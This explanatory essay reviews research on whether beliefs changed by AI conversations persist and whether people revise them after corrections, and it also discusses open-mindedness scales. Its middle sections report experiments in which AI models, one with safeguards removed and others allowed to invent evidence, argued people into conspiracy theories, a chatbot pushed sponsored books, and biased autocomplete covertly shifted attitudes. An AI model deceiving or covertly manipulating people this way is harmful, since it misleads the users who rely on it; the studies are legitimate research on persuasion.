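To calculate the retention ratio, researchers have to recontact the same people, and some never reply, which can make the ratio too high. Suppose 100 people talk to the chatbot about the school week. Half of them move 20 points and half don't move, so the average effect is 10 points. A month later, 25 of those who moved have kept the change and 25 have gone back to their old views. The true effect is now 5 points, a ratio of 0.5. But suppose the 25 who went back ignore the follow-up email, and so do 25 of the people who never moved. The 50 who answer show an average effect of 10 points, so the researcher reports a ratio of 1.

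The simplest way for researchers to deal with this is to assume that everyone who failed to reply has gone back to their starting belief, which in this example gives the right answer of 0.5. They can also give more weight to the kinds of people who were less likely to reply, so that a person counts double if only half of those like her replied. But weighting corrects only for differences recorded before the gap. It would not help here, because on the day of the conversation the people who would later go back to their starting belief gave the same answers as those who would not.

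If more people return from one group than from the other, researchers can calculate Lee bounds. They discard the surplus from the group with more returners, once by dropping the highest scorers and once by dropping the lowest. The two results give a range for the effect.

### What researchers found when they went back

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) made durability a standard question about AI persuasion. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated their belief in a summary of it from 0 to 100. Some of them then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to talk them out of the theory by answering their evidence. The rest discussed something unrelated. The conversations about the theory averaged about eight minutes and lowered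 belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversations did. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the difference was 12.3 points.

The researchers recontacted participants in the original experiment after 10 days and again after two months. At both times, average belief was within a point of where it had been right after the conversation, a retention ratio of about 1. About 14 per cent of participants did not complete the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that these participants had all returned to their starting belief, the effect was still 12.7 points, about three quarters of the original.

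In September 2026 Costello and colleagues posted a correction in the study's public data archive. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the corrected summary still reports a fall in belief of about 20 per cent that lasted two months. The more detailed figures above are from 2024, before the correction.

Effects on political opinions have faded much faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Among people recontacted a month after talking to GPT-4o in one of the experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained.

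*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. The study compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, on ten British policy questions. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, 2,782 participants, roughly seven in ten of those who had discussed policy, rated their views again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14 per cent of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, or 5 per cent.

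Return rates did not differ between people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human, and the AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger after the researchers checked for selective return. But the ratios of remaining to initial effect are too uncertain to show that opinions formed with an AI fade more slowly. The humans' remaining effect could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to 1.9 points, a quarter of their initial effect. The researchers also did not publish their plan for the follow-up in advance.

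In a separate experiment, the same team gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI donated nearly 15 pence more than people who had talked to a canvasser. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave them another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

| What the conversation was about | Delay | Retention ratio | Source |
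|---|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy theory the person believed | 2 months | about 1 (0.76 if everyone who dropped out reverted) | Costello and colleagues |
| British political issues | 1 month | 0.36 to 0.42 | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| British policy, AI persuader | 5 to 10 months | 0.14 | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| British policy, human persuader | 5 to 10 months | 0.05 | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |

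How well effects last varies just as much in shorter studies. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats who chatted for five minutes with a bot about how Republicans think about environmental policy felt warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect had gone within a week. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), which had only about fifty participants, a chatbot's effect on moral judgements was larger after two weeks than straight after the conversation, with a retention ratio of about 1.2. A larger experiment on intellectual humility, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), reports a ratio of 1.02 after 14 days.

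No one has directly tested why the conspiracy effect lasted when the political effects did not. The AI in the conspiracy experiment answered each person's reasons, which may have given them more to remember. People also keep hearing about immigration or taxation after a study ends, but few hear anything new about the moon landings. A policy opinion also depends partly on values, which a list of facts may shift only briefly.

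### When the follow-up asks about something else

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, repeated the debunking conversations within days of the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the September 2025 murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. People who believed somebody was hiding the truth talked to a Gemini model that argued against them, read a list of 15 facts, or discussed something unrelated. In both experiments, the debunking conversations lowered belief by about 7 points compared with the unrelated ones. This was less than half the fall in the original 2024 experiment.

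The researchers then waited for another alarming event and asked about it. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police caught a second gunman. Among the 270 believers who came back, those who had debated the first attempt with the AI had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about the second would stay hidden. After Kirk's murder, the later event was an attack on a Mormon church in Michigan, and the debunking conversations had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about it.

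The Kirk follow-up also asked about other popular conspiracy theories, such as the idea that small secret groups run world politics. People who had talked to the debunking AI scored 3.3 points lower than the others, a difference that was barely statistically significant. But 86 per cent of them had returned for the follow-up, against 82 per cent of the others, and on one measure those who returned had moved further during the conversation than those who did not. Weighting for who returned cut the difference to 2.3 points, which was no longer significant.

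Costello and colleagues also ran a persistence analysis, which measures how strongly a larger drop in belief during the conversation predicted less conspiratorial answers a month later, given people's starting beliefs. They estimate that 12 per cent of the change in people's beliefs about Kirk carried over to the church attack and 19 per cent to the other theories. The analysis includes changes from any cause, even in the control group, so it does not measure the effect of the AI, and the researchers call the results only suggestive.

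These percentages measure whether an argument about one event carries over to another. This is useful for studying closed minds, since closure can spread from a single belief to a whole subject. But the percentages are not retention ratios and do not show how long the original change lasted, because the later questions were not about the belief the AI had discussed.

### Why careful thought makes beliefs last

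Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model grew out of an attempt to explain why some persuasion lasts and some does not. "Elaboration" is how much a person thinks about the arguments. At the high end of the scale, people examine the reasons closely, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route to persuasion. At the low end, they rely on cues such as the speaker's charm or the number of arguments, which is the peripheral route. According to the model, attitudes formed through the central route last longer and stand up better to attack.

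Someone who thinks an argument through connects it to things she already knows and may add arguments of her own. If she forgets one reason she still has the others, so the belief lasts. She also has replies ready if somebody attacks it. Someone who agreed only because the speaker had a reassuring voice has little reason to keep the belief once she forgets the voice. Haugtvedt and Petty reported in 1992 that people who enjoy thinking hard kept their new attitudes for longer and were harder to talk out of them.

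One would also expect a closed belief to persist and resist change, so a tester who looked only for these two features could not distinguish a pupil who had thought hard from one who had stopped thinking. The model also does not require the thinking to be fair. A pupil who works through every argument on one side and none on the other may hold her belief just as long.

Persistence and resistance need not go together. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) argue that "attitude strength" is an umbrella term for several outcomes with different causes and processes. If they are right, a belief's survival does not show that it would resist an attack. The evidence on what produces resistance is also less clear than the theory. In a thesis at Queen's University in Canada, Isaac Lindenberger tried to separate the effect of thinking carefully from the effect of feeling that one has. He found no clear evidence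 that each contributes separately to resistance, though his experiments may have been too weak to detect this.

The conspiracy experiments suggest that AI can change beliefs by giving people reasons to consider. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed parts of the debunking conversation one at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people. In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. Telling participants that the AI meant to persuade them, presenting the exchange as a debate or halving the length of the AI's replies made no detectable difference. When instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the AI used stories and emotional appeals, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's theory had an estimated 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation.

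These experiments could detect only large differences, so some of the other ingredients may matter a little. The instruction not to use evidence also removed facts, sources and precise claims together, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. The researchers measured belief straight after the conversation, so they did not test the model's prediction that changes from evidence last longer than changes from stories.

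People can also reason carefully from bad evidence. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's beliefs moved than the number of accurate claims. People barely noticed when more of the claims were false. In the earlier study of 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A person can therefore think carefully about what an AI has told her and form a durable belief that the facts don't support. She may still drop that belief at once when somebody corrects the false claims.

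The comparison with human persuaders was an unplanned test of the model. The AI replied almost instantly with about 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this may have left people less time to think of objections to what the AI wrote. Under the model, the AI's effects should then fade faster. The study did not find this, but so little of either effect remained after ten months that the result is weak evidence against the model.

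### Why a lasting belief may still be open

A belief can last without being closed. Under Bayes' rule, a person who has updated correctly has no reason to change her credence until new evidence arrives. A pupil who was rightly 90 per cent sure in March that the village pond is clean should still be 90 per cent sure in September if the pond has not changed and she has heard nothing new. Her retention ratio would be 1, the same as that of a classmate who will never reconsider the matter.

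One class's tutor prepared pupils for the red test strip by explaining about the alga, while the other class's tutor did it by calling critics cranks. Six months later both classes might still be 90 per cent sure, and a survey that only asked pupils what they believe would find no difference between them.

Pupils may come across some counter-evidence in six months, and a belief that survived it would show some resistance. But the researcher would not know who had met which evidence, how strong it was, or whether they had noticed it. Pupils may also avoid the evidence because their minds are closed, or miss it because nobody they know talks about ponds. The researcher would have to present the evidence herself to find out which, and then she would be measuring responsiveness.

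### Why a fading belief may not be open

A low retention ratio is not a reliable sign of openness either. Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman in March that a heat pump would suit her house, and in June she tells a researcher that it wouldn't. She may have read a surveyor's report on her walls and weighed it against what the chatbot told her. Or she may have forgotten the running costs the chatbot quoted and gone back to what her father always said about heat pumps. The ratio is the same in both cases, but she reconsidered the belief only in the first.

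Forgetting is probably the more common explanation, since participants in most experiments talk to the AI for a few minutes about something they may not care about. *Attitudes Over Time*, a chapter from the mid-2000s on how attitudes persist and change, argues that an attitude's stability depends on the person's earlier attitude, the other relevant information that comes to mind, and how the two compare. If the AI's arguments no longer come to mind when a researcher asks the question again, the person's answer will depend mostly on their earlier attitude.

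When an AI has argued against a closed belief, the fading of its effect may even be a sign that the belief is still closed. For example, a man might give up a conspiracy theory during a conversation, then return to it within a week because his friends tell him that the AI is part of the plot. His retention ratio would be low, and he would have returned to his old belief without weighing anything. The durable effects that Costello and colleagues found in 2024 are therefore evidence that many of the conspiracy beliefs people held before the conversation were open to argument. The follow-up did not test how open people were afterwards to evidence in favour of the conspiracy. An AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, and measuring whether such a belief lasts would not show whether people would give it up when corrected.

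An average also doesn't show how a lasting effect is spread across people. If 14 per cent of an effect remains after ten months, everyone may have kept about a seventh of their change, or one person in seven may have kept all of it and the rest none. In the second case, someone looking for closed minds would want to find those few people, who might have good reasons for keeping the belief or might have stopped listening to objections. A single rating can't identify them reliably, because people's answers vary from day to day even when their beliefs stay the same. Asking each person several questions about the same belief, on more than one date, would help.

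### What durability is needed for

Researchers still need to measure durability, because otherwise they can misread a test of responsiveness. Suppose a class left the lesson 90 per cent sure that the pond is clean, and three months later a tester shows them the red strip, after which their credence is 50 per cent. Measured from 90 per cent, their responsiveness is about 1.6, which looks like a large overreaction. But suppose forgetting had already lowered their credence to 80 per cent before the test. Their odds were then 4 to 1, and the strip should divide them by four, which gives 50 per cent, so the class responded correctly.

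The tester can separate fading from a response to the evidence by asking everyone for their credence just before showing the strip. But asking may prompt pupils to defend the answer they have just given, so she could instead show the strip to a randomly chosen half of the class. The fall in credence among pupils who don't see the strip is fading, and any further fall among those who do is a response to the evidence.

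A researcher also needs to check that pupils still hold the belief being tested. Pupils who have forgotten the lesson may accept a counter-argument easily because they have nothing to set against it. Their tutor would then seem better at keeping minds open than a tutor whose pupils remember the lesson. A fair comparison requires two groups who learned the material equally well and still hold the belief about equally firmly when they see the counter-evidence.

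Durability also helps researchers judge whether a belief really changed. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattentive answers, or answers meant to please the researchers, would be unlikely to leave a detectable effect five to ten months later. Durability also indicates how much a closed belief matters, since one that disappears within a week does less harm than one that a person keeps for years. Hackenburg and colleagues' figure of 14 per cent may understate what happens outside experiments, where people can return to the same chatbot every day. They want to know whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect, which researchers can't learn from one conversation and one follow-up.

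## Do beliefs formed with an AI give way to later counter-evidence?

Many experiments have measured how far an AI can move people's beliefs, and some researchers have gone back later to see whether the change lasted. Very few have tried to move the beliefs back again by giving people reasons against them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, came closest. They had an AI talk people into conspiracy theories, and then had another AI correct what the first had told them. (A newer version of the paper adds a fourth study and has the title *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.)

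### Into a conspiracy theory and out again

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk with an AI that argued either that the theory was true ("bunking") or that it was false ("debunking"). Participants rated their belief again afterwards. Because everyone began undecided, the researchers could assign anyone to either arm, which let them separate the effects of the conversations from existing differences between believers and sceptics.

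The conversations typically lasted between five and ten minutes, and 3,996 American adults took part in four studies:

- Study 1 (1,092 people) used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed.
- Study 2 (814 people) used the ordinary GPT-4o.
- Study 3 (818 people) used the ordinary GPT-4o, with instructions to make only accurate claims.
- Study 4 (1,272 people) used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Grok 4, with permission to invent evidence.

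In Study 1, belief averaged about 55 at the start. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by about 12 when the AI argued against it. One participant's belief in the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99.

The researchers then told the people in the bunking arm, in writing, that the AI had deceived them, and gave them a second conversation with another instance of the AI. The correcting AI could read the first conversation, including the instructions behind it. It was instructed to use its first message to rebut all the incorrect points, and to give the person critical thinking tools for the future. Participants could send it up to ten messages or stop after one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. (The figures don't quite add up, probably because the researchers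 adjusted some for people's starting beliefs.) In Study 2 the correction cut belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 below the starting level.

In Study 4, Claude, Gemini and Grok raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for a theory ("bunking"). GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. Corrections again reversed the effect of bunking.

So on average, a detailed correction fully undid a belief that people had acquired from an AI a few minutes earlier. This is good evidence that people can usually still reconsider what a persuasive and often dishonest AI told them in a short conversation. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen outside the experiment.

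### How far should the correction have moved them?

Responses to a correction that withdraws the original evidence are easier to judge than responses to new counter-evidence, because they can be compared with the person's starting belief. If an AI's case raised someone's confidence in a theory from 55 to 69 per cent, she treated that case as nearly twice as likely to be made if the theory was true as if it was false. If she then learns that the AI would have argued the same way regardless, the fact that it argued for the theory is no longer evidence, and she should return to about 55 per cent. She may reasonably stop a little above that, since some of the facts the AI gave her were accurate.

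Participants' ratings in Study 1 fell past 55 to about 49. The correcting AI may have given them new reasons against the theory, which they could reasonably take into account. They may also have thought the theory was less likely to be true if its best advocate had needed to make things up. Or they may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that this last effect is small in online experiments, but most experimenters do not tell participants outright that what they have just heard was false.

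Some effect of the AI's argument may also have remained even though belief fell below its starting level. People in the debunking arm, who had never heard the case for the theory, ended at about 43. People who heard that case and then the correction ended about 6 points higher. The gap could be a lasting effect of the false case, or it could have arisen because the correcting AI concentrated on false claims while the debunking AI was free to use every argument against the theory. The design cannot separate these explanations.

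Some people may also have dropped their new belief entirely while others kept it, and the person who reached 99 could be in either group.

### Why the test was an easy one

The correction came immediately, before anyone had repeated the theory to a friend or based anything else on it. It came from the same kind of source as the original argument, and people who said they trusted AI were more easily persuaded than others, whichever direction the AI argued. The correction also began by telling people they had been deceived.

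That disclosure probably explains part of the result. In an experiment on policy opinions, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people who learned beforehand that a chatbot was meant to persuade them moved 6.83 points less than people who did not. They also reported arguing back more in their heads and rated the chatbot as more manipulative. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, warnings that ChatGPT leaned towards the opposing party made it less persuasive. However, announcing the AI's intention to persuade made no detectable difference in the earlier conspiracy experiments. Still, if people can discount an argument because of who is making it, a correction that starts by discrediting the AI will shift belief even if the rest of the correction has no effect.

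The disclosure would also discredit any claim by the AI that critics are part of the plot, because people would learn that the AI had lied to them. Outside an experiment, nobody tells them this, so they still trust the AI when they meet counter-evidence in a newspaper or from a sceptical relative.

An AI can persuade people without lying, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Costello and colleagues found that conversations in Studies 1 and 2 that scored in the top quarter for accuracy still raised belief in the theory by around 11 points. A correction that only rebuts false claims offers little to someone persuaded this way, who needs the facts the AI left out.

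The two arms were also treated unequally. In the first three studies, only people in the bunking arm had a second conversation, so there was no test of whether people whom the AI had talked out of a theory would listen to reasons for it. In Study 4 both arms had one, and the effect of debunking survived. This could mean that people give up what they learned from false claims and keep what they learned from true ones, which would be encouraging. But the second AI's job was to correct false claims, not to make the best case for the theory, and it would have had little to correct if the first AI had argued against the theory with mostly accurate claims. Participants may have kept their new belief because they heard little against it, in which case the result does not show whether they were open to revising it.

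Finally, nobody received a bad correction, so the experiment can't measure whether people accept good corrections and reject bad ones. A fall of 19 points could come from people who weighed the correction carefully or from people who agree with whoever spoke last, and these participants had just accepted a partly invented case.

Costello and colleagues found earlier that debunking works much less well without evidence, which suggests that people respond to the quality of an argument. But those participants already held their beliefs before they talked to the AI, so the result does not show how people treat weak objections to something an AI has taught them.

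### What survives a retraction

For about fifty years, psychologists have studied what happens to beliefs after their basis disappears, and their results are less reassuring. In the classic experiments, reported in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked people to tell genuine suicide notes from invented ones, supposedly to test their sensitivity to others. They gave people false scores unrelated to their performance. According to *Belief Perseverance* on the website Changing Minds, a third of participants heard that they had got 10 out of 25 right, a third 17 and a third 24.

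The researchers then explained that they had fixed the scores in advance and assigned them at random. Participants understood and accepted this. Yet people given high false scores still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than people given low ones, an effect psychologists call belief perseverance.

The first experiment had 60 female high-school students and the second had 144 female undergraduates. In the second, other people watched and overheard both the test and the debriefing. Ross and colleagues report that these observers also kept their first impressions of how able the person was. Vanity can't be the whole explanation, because the observers' own ability wasn't being tested. The researchers pointed instead to the explanations that people construct for a score. Someone who hears that she scored 24 may recall how quickly she notices when a friend is upset,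 and she still has that memory after she learns the score was false.

Ross and his colleagues also tried a fuller "process" debriefing, in which they told people that the scores were false and described how first impressions can outlive the evidence for them. This generally removed people's mistaken views of themselves. The correction in the conspiracy experiments was similar in that it offered critical thinking tools as well as rebuttals, which may be one reason it worked so well.

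Later experiments on misinformation have a similar structure. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical one, in which people read an invented news report about a waterworks that shut down after many dead fish appeared in the water. The report first says that a company had dumped toxic chemicals there, then later says that there was no evidence against the company, which had complied with all standards. Many readers still agree that the company dumped the chemicals and should take responsibility. This is the continued influence effect, in which retracted information keeps affecting people's judgements.

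The size of the effect varies between studies. *Enhancing misinformation correction* studied 876 people whose average opinion on an issue began at a neutral 4.08. Misinformation raised it to 4.82, and a retraction lowered it to 4.62, undoing 0.20 of the 0.74 shift, or 27 per cent. In Study 1 of the conspiracy experiments, the correction moved belief back by about 140 per cent of the shift.

A simple retraction tells people that a claim was wrong. In the tailored conversation, the correcting AI could answer each claim and offer another explanation of the events, and participants could ask it questions. These treatments are so different that the gap does not establish a difference between beliefs formed with an AI and beliefs formed by reading.

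The effect may not appear in other settings. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which people read a damaging claim about a person and then a retraction. One found that the retracted claim had a small continued influence, two found none, and the combined results were inconclusive.

### Two ways of counting a correction as a success

Reviewers of this research disagree about how well corrections work, partly because they measure success differently. Chan and Albarracín combined 75 studies of misinformation about science and concluded that attempts to debunk it were, on average, unsuccessful. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) disputes this conclusion.

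*Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) sets out the method behind the disputed result. It uses two quantities:

correction effect = how much belief falls after the correction

persistence effect = how far belief remains above its level before the misinformation

The reviewers gave the persistence effect a negative sign and pooled it with the correction effect, so a score of zero means that the correction removed about half of the misinformation's effect.

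This choice changes whether the retraction in the experiment with 876 people counts as a success. The correction effect was 0.26 standard deviations and the persistence effect was 0.52. Averaging 0.26 and −0.52 gives −0.13, so the retraction counts as a failure by that method even though it moved people in the right direction. The conspiracy correction would count as a success by either method, because belief fell a long way and ended below where it started.

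For research on closed minds, it makes sense to report the correction effect and the persistence effect separately. The correction effect measures whether people respond to reasons against a belief, and the persistence effect measures whether they respond enough. Someone who gives up a quarter of a mistaken change in belief has responded, though not enough, while someone who gives up none of it has not responded.

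A meta-analysis of 32 continued-influence experiments with 6,527 people also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation. They worked less well when time had passed since the misinformation, when people had met it several times, or when it had come from a credible source. In the conspiracy experiments, an AI corrected an AI within minutes, after a single conversation. Someone who has used the same trusted chatbot every evening for a year would be harder to correct on all these counts.

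Corrections can also wear off. In *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, Chae, Groeling and Song (2026) followed 6,983 people in two panel experiments on fact-checks, whose influence often fades quickly. Costello and colleagues measured belief straight after the correction, so some participants may have moved back towards the theory once they had forgotten the rebuttal.

### Telling people that the AI was biased

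In two other sets of experiments, an AI influenced people, and researchers then told them that the AI had not been neutral but gave them no counter-argument.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about public issues, some with an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the attitudes of people who received them moved towards it. Warning some people about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did debriefing others immediately afterwards, as PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports.

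Most of the writers had not noticed the bias and denied that the assistant had influenced them. A person who thinks an opinion is her own has no reason to drop it when she learns that her software was biased. She has also written out arguments for it, and she may still believe them after the assistant is discredited, much as people in a 1975 study held on to their reasons for a false score. Her attitude has persisted, but nobody has offered her a reason against it, so we can't say that it is closed to revision.

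Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested choices instead of opinions. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". When the chatbot was instructed to push these books, 61.2 per cent of people chose one, against 22.4 per cent of those using the search engine. Participants could then keep the book or take a dollar, and roughly a third kept the book.

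The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had pushed the sponsored books. Among people who had used the search engine, it fell by 1.2 points, which was not distinguishable from chance. Most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

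Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion created choices people were willing to sustain. But people who kept their book may not have been stubborn. Books were sponsored at random, so sponsorship is no evidence of whether a book is good, and someone who learns that the chatbot's praise was worthless can still like the sound of the plot. The share keeping their book also fell by 5 points in a group that had known about the sponsorship from the start and had seen labels on the books. That group can't have been reacting to the discovery that some books were sponsored, but may have been reacting to the fuller account of the experiment.

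### What a fair test of both arms would add

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given people a counter-argument days or weeks after a conversation with an AI, or from a source unconnected with it. The conspiracy experiments could be extended to do this, mainly by giving participants in both arms equally strong arguments against what they had just come to believe.

Suppose the AI has moved one group to 69 per cent belief and another to 43, as in Study 1, and that a third group, with no AI conversation, is still at 55. The researchers give each group new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, counting against whatever the AI argued. They split the third group, so that half see evidence against the theory and half see evidence for it. Bayes' rule then gives these targets:

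| Group | Belief before the evidence | Direction of the evidence | Belief it warrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI argued for the theory | 69% | against | 36% |
| AI argued against the theory | 43% | for | 75% |
| No AI conversation | 55% | against | 23% |
| No AI conversation | 55% | for | 83% |

Most people would probably fall short of these targets, and the group with no AI conversation measures the usual shortfall. If that group made half the warranted change, and the people whom the AI had talked out of the theory made a tenth of it, the debunking conversation would have made people less responsive to counter-evidence, even though it taught them something true. The existing studies could not have detected this because none had a group without persuasion and none gave participants strong arguments against the debunking.

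Each group would also need a version with weak counter-evidence, such as an anonymous comment. The researchers could test the disclosure separately by telling only half the participants about the AI's instructions. If belief fell as far without the disclosure as with it, the arguments would account for the drop.

Both groups would need to receive the counter-evidence in the same form. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, so a group that got the counter-evidence in conversation would look more open than one that read it. The source of the counter-evidence matters as well. *AI Claims Authority* (Chen, Dai and Mou, 2026) found that an AI correcting misinformation seemed less credible when it appealed to authority. Researchers could attribute the same text to a chatbot for some people and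 to a named human expert for others, and compare the results.

Conspiracy theories are a poor subject for this design. There is seldom strong, honest evidence for a false theory, so the researchers would have to invent it, misleading the people the AI had just corrected. Better subjects are claims with real evidence on both sides, or small factual questions like the one about the village pond, where a test result can come out either way without anyone having to lie.

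## Can a questionnaire show whether someone has become less open-minded?

A questionnaire is much easier to give than a test with counter-evidence. It takes a few minutes and suits any subject, so a school could hand it out before and after a year with an AI tutor. Since the 1990s, psychologists have used questionnaires to measure actively open-minded thinking (AOT), the tendency to look for reasons against one's own view and weigh them fairly. If a tutor made pupils less open-minded, their scores should fall.

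### Where the scales came from

The psychologist Jonathan Baron named actively open-minded thinking in the 1980s, and Keith Stanovich and Richard West published a scale for it in 1997. Stanovich and Toplak (2023) describe how the scale changed in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*. The first version combined new items about evidence, alternatives and hasty decisions with items from older scales of dogmatism and openness. In 1999 the group added nine items on whether people treat their beliefs as part of themselves. The scale had 41 items by 2007, and a later version had 30.

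The scale included so many borrowed items that its total was hard to interpret. *Actively open-minded thinking* (2018), which introduced a 17-item version, reports that the scale covers four separate dimensions, so two people could have the same total but quite different scores on the individual dimensions. Stanovich and Toplak reply that three of the four consisted mostly of items they have since dropped.

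Researchers now mostly use short versions of the actively open-minded thinking (AOT) scale, which differ in emphasis. In *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020) selected eight items on that belief alone and called the scale AOT-E, for "evidence". Baron's current version, in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, has 11 items, with more on overconfidence than before. Stanovich and Toplak now recommend a 13-item version that also covers intuition and quick decisions.

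People rate how much they agree with each statement. Some statements favour openness, such as that people should take account of evidence against their opinions. Others oppose it, such as that changing your mind is a sign of weakness. The tester reverses the answers to these, which on a six-point scale means subtracting each answer from 7.

Suppose Tom, who hardly moved when the test strip turned red, fills in the eight AOT-E items. Three favour openness: considering new possibilities, taking contrary evidence into account, and revising beliefs when new evidence arrives. He answers 6, 5 and 5. The other five are about persevering in a belief despite the evidence, having some beliefs too important to abandon, disregarding conflicting evidence, being impossible to talk out of what one knows is right, and putting loyalty to principles above open-mindedness. He answers 2, 4, 1, 3 and 3, which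 become 5, 3, 6, 4 and 4. His average is 4.75, and on a scale from 0 to 100 this is:

100 × (4.75 − 1) ÷ (6 − 1) = 75

The 375 Americans in the first study by Pennycook and colleagues averaged 69.8. By his own account, Tom is more open-minded than most people, but evidence that should have lowered his confidence by 21 points lowered it by one.

### How much noise there is in a score

The usual measure of a scale's reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 if people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others. Alpha for AOT-E was 0.87 in that first study and 0.72 in a more representative American sample. Stanovich and Toplak estimate 0.84 for their 13 items. Other short versions have done worse. *The role of actively open-minded thinking*, on attitudes to genome-edited food, reports 0.70 in the United States and 0.62 in Switzerland. A seven-item version reached only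 0.61 in *Can science fiction engagement predict identification with all humanity?*

In the genome-editing study, an item about experts admitting uncertainty correlated negatively with the rest of the scale in both countries. Baron has since reworded a very similar item and says the new version fits the other items much better.

Low reliability makes it hard to say whether one person has changed. A common rule counts a change as real only if it is larger than

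1.96 × √2 × standard deviation × √(1 − alpha)

On a scale with an alpha of 0.87, a pupil's score has to fall by one standard deviation before a teacher can be confident that the fall is more than noise, and with an alpha of 0.62 it has to fall by 1.7. Group averages are much steadier, so the scales are better suited to comparing classes than to assessing individual pupils.

### What the scores predict

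AOT scores predict good reasoning surprisingly well, given that the scale is a list of opinions about thinking. Stanovich and Toplak's 30-item version correlated with all 20 parts of their test of rational thinking, which includes many problems with a tempting wrong answer. In 17 of those parts, it improved prediction beyond cognitive ability alone. People with high scores also tend to be less superstitious, with correlations between −0.38 and −0.59 in several samples. The link with conspiracy beliefs is weaker and varies more, from −0.07 to −0.48. Other researchers have linked high scores to accurate forecasting and scepticism about fake news.

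These correlations are strong for psychology, but they leave much unexplained. A correlation of −0.44 means that the scores account for about a fifth of the variation in how superstitious people are.

Intellectual humility means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and may need revising. A simple correlation between humility and avoiding false news doesn't show that humbler people have better judgment, because a person could avoid false news by doubting everything. Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024), in *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*, found that people with higher humility scores were better at telling true from false, and not just more inclined to call things false. In a memory study, *Knowing what you know*, humbler people were also better at distinguishing items they had seen before from new ones, whether or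 not the items suited their beliefs. Being selective about which claims to accept requires this kind of ability, although neither study asked people to revise a belief.

### Reasons to distrust the scores

Most AOT items are about what people *should* do, and people can endorse a standard without following it. Baron warns on his page that the scale is "not a measure of thinking itself". He designed it to test whether the way people think is related to their beliefs about how they ought to think. People who endorse these standards do reason better on average, so their answers give some information about their reasoning. However, Baron thinks people may sincerely endorse the standards and follow them on most subjects except those they feel strongly committed about.

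The scales also make it easy for people to flatter themselves. Few people like to say that they ignore evidence, and only 19 per cent of the first AOT-E sample scored at or below the midpoint. Stanovich and Toplak suspect that when people read the word "belief" they think of something easy to give up, such as a preference for Pepsi over Coke. Someone who says she would change her mind might be less sure if the item mentioned her vote in the last presidential election. *The Validity of the General Intellectual Humility Scale* (Westbrook, 2021) discusses the related worry that people who lack humility may not know that they lack it.

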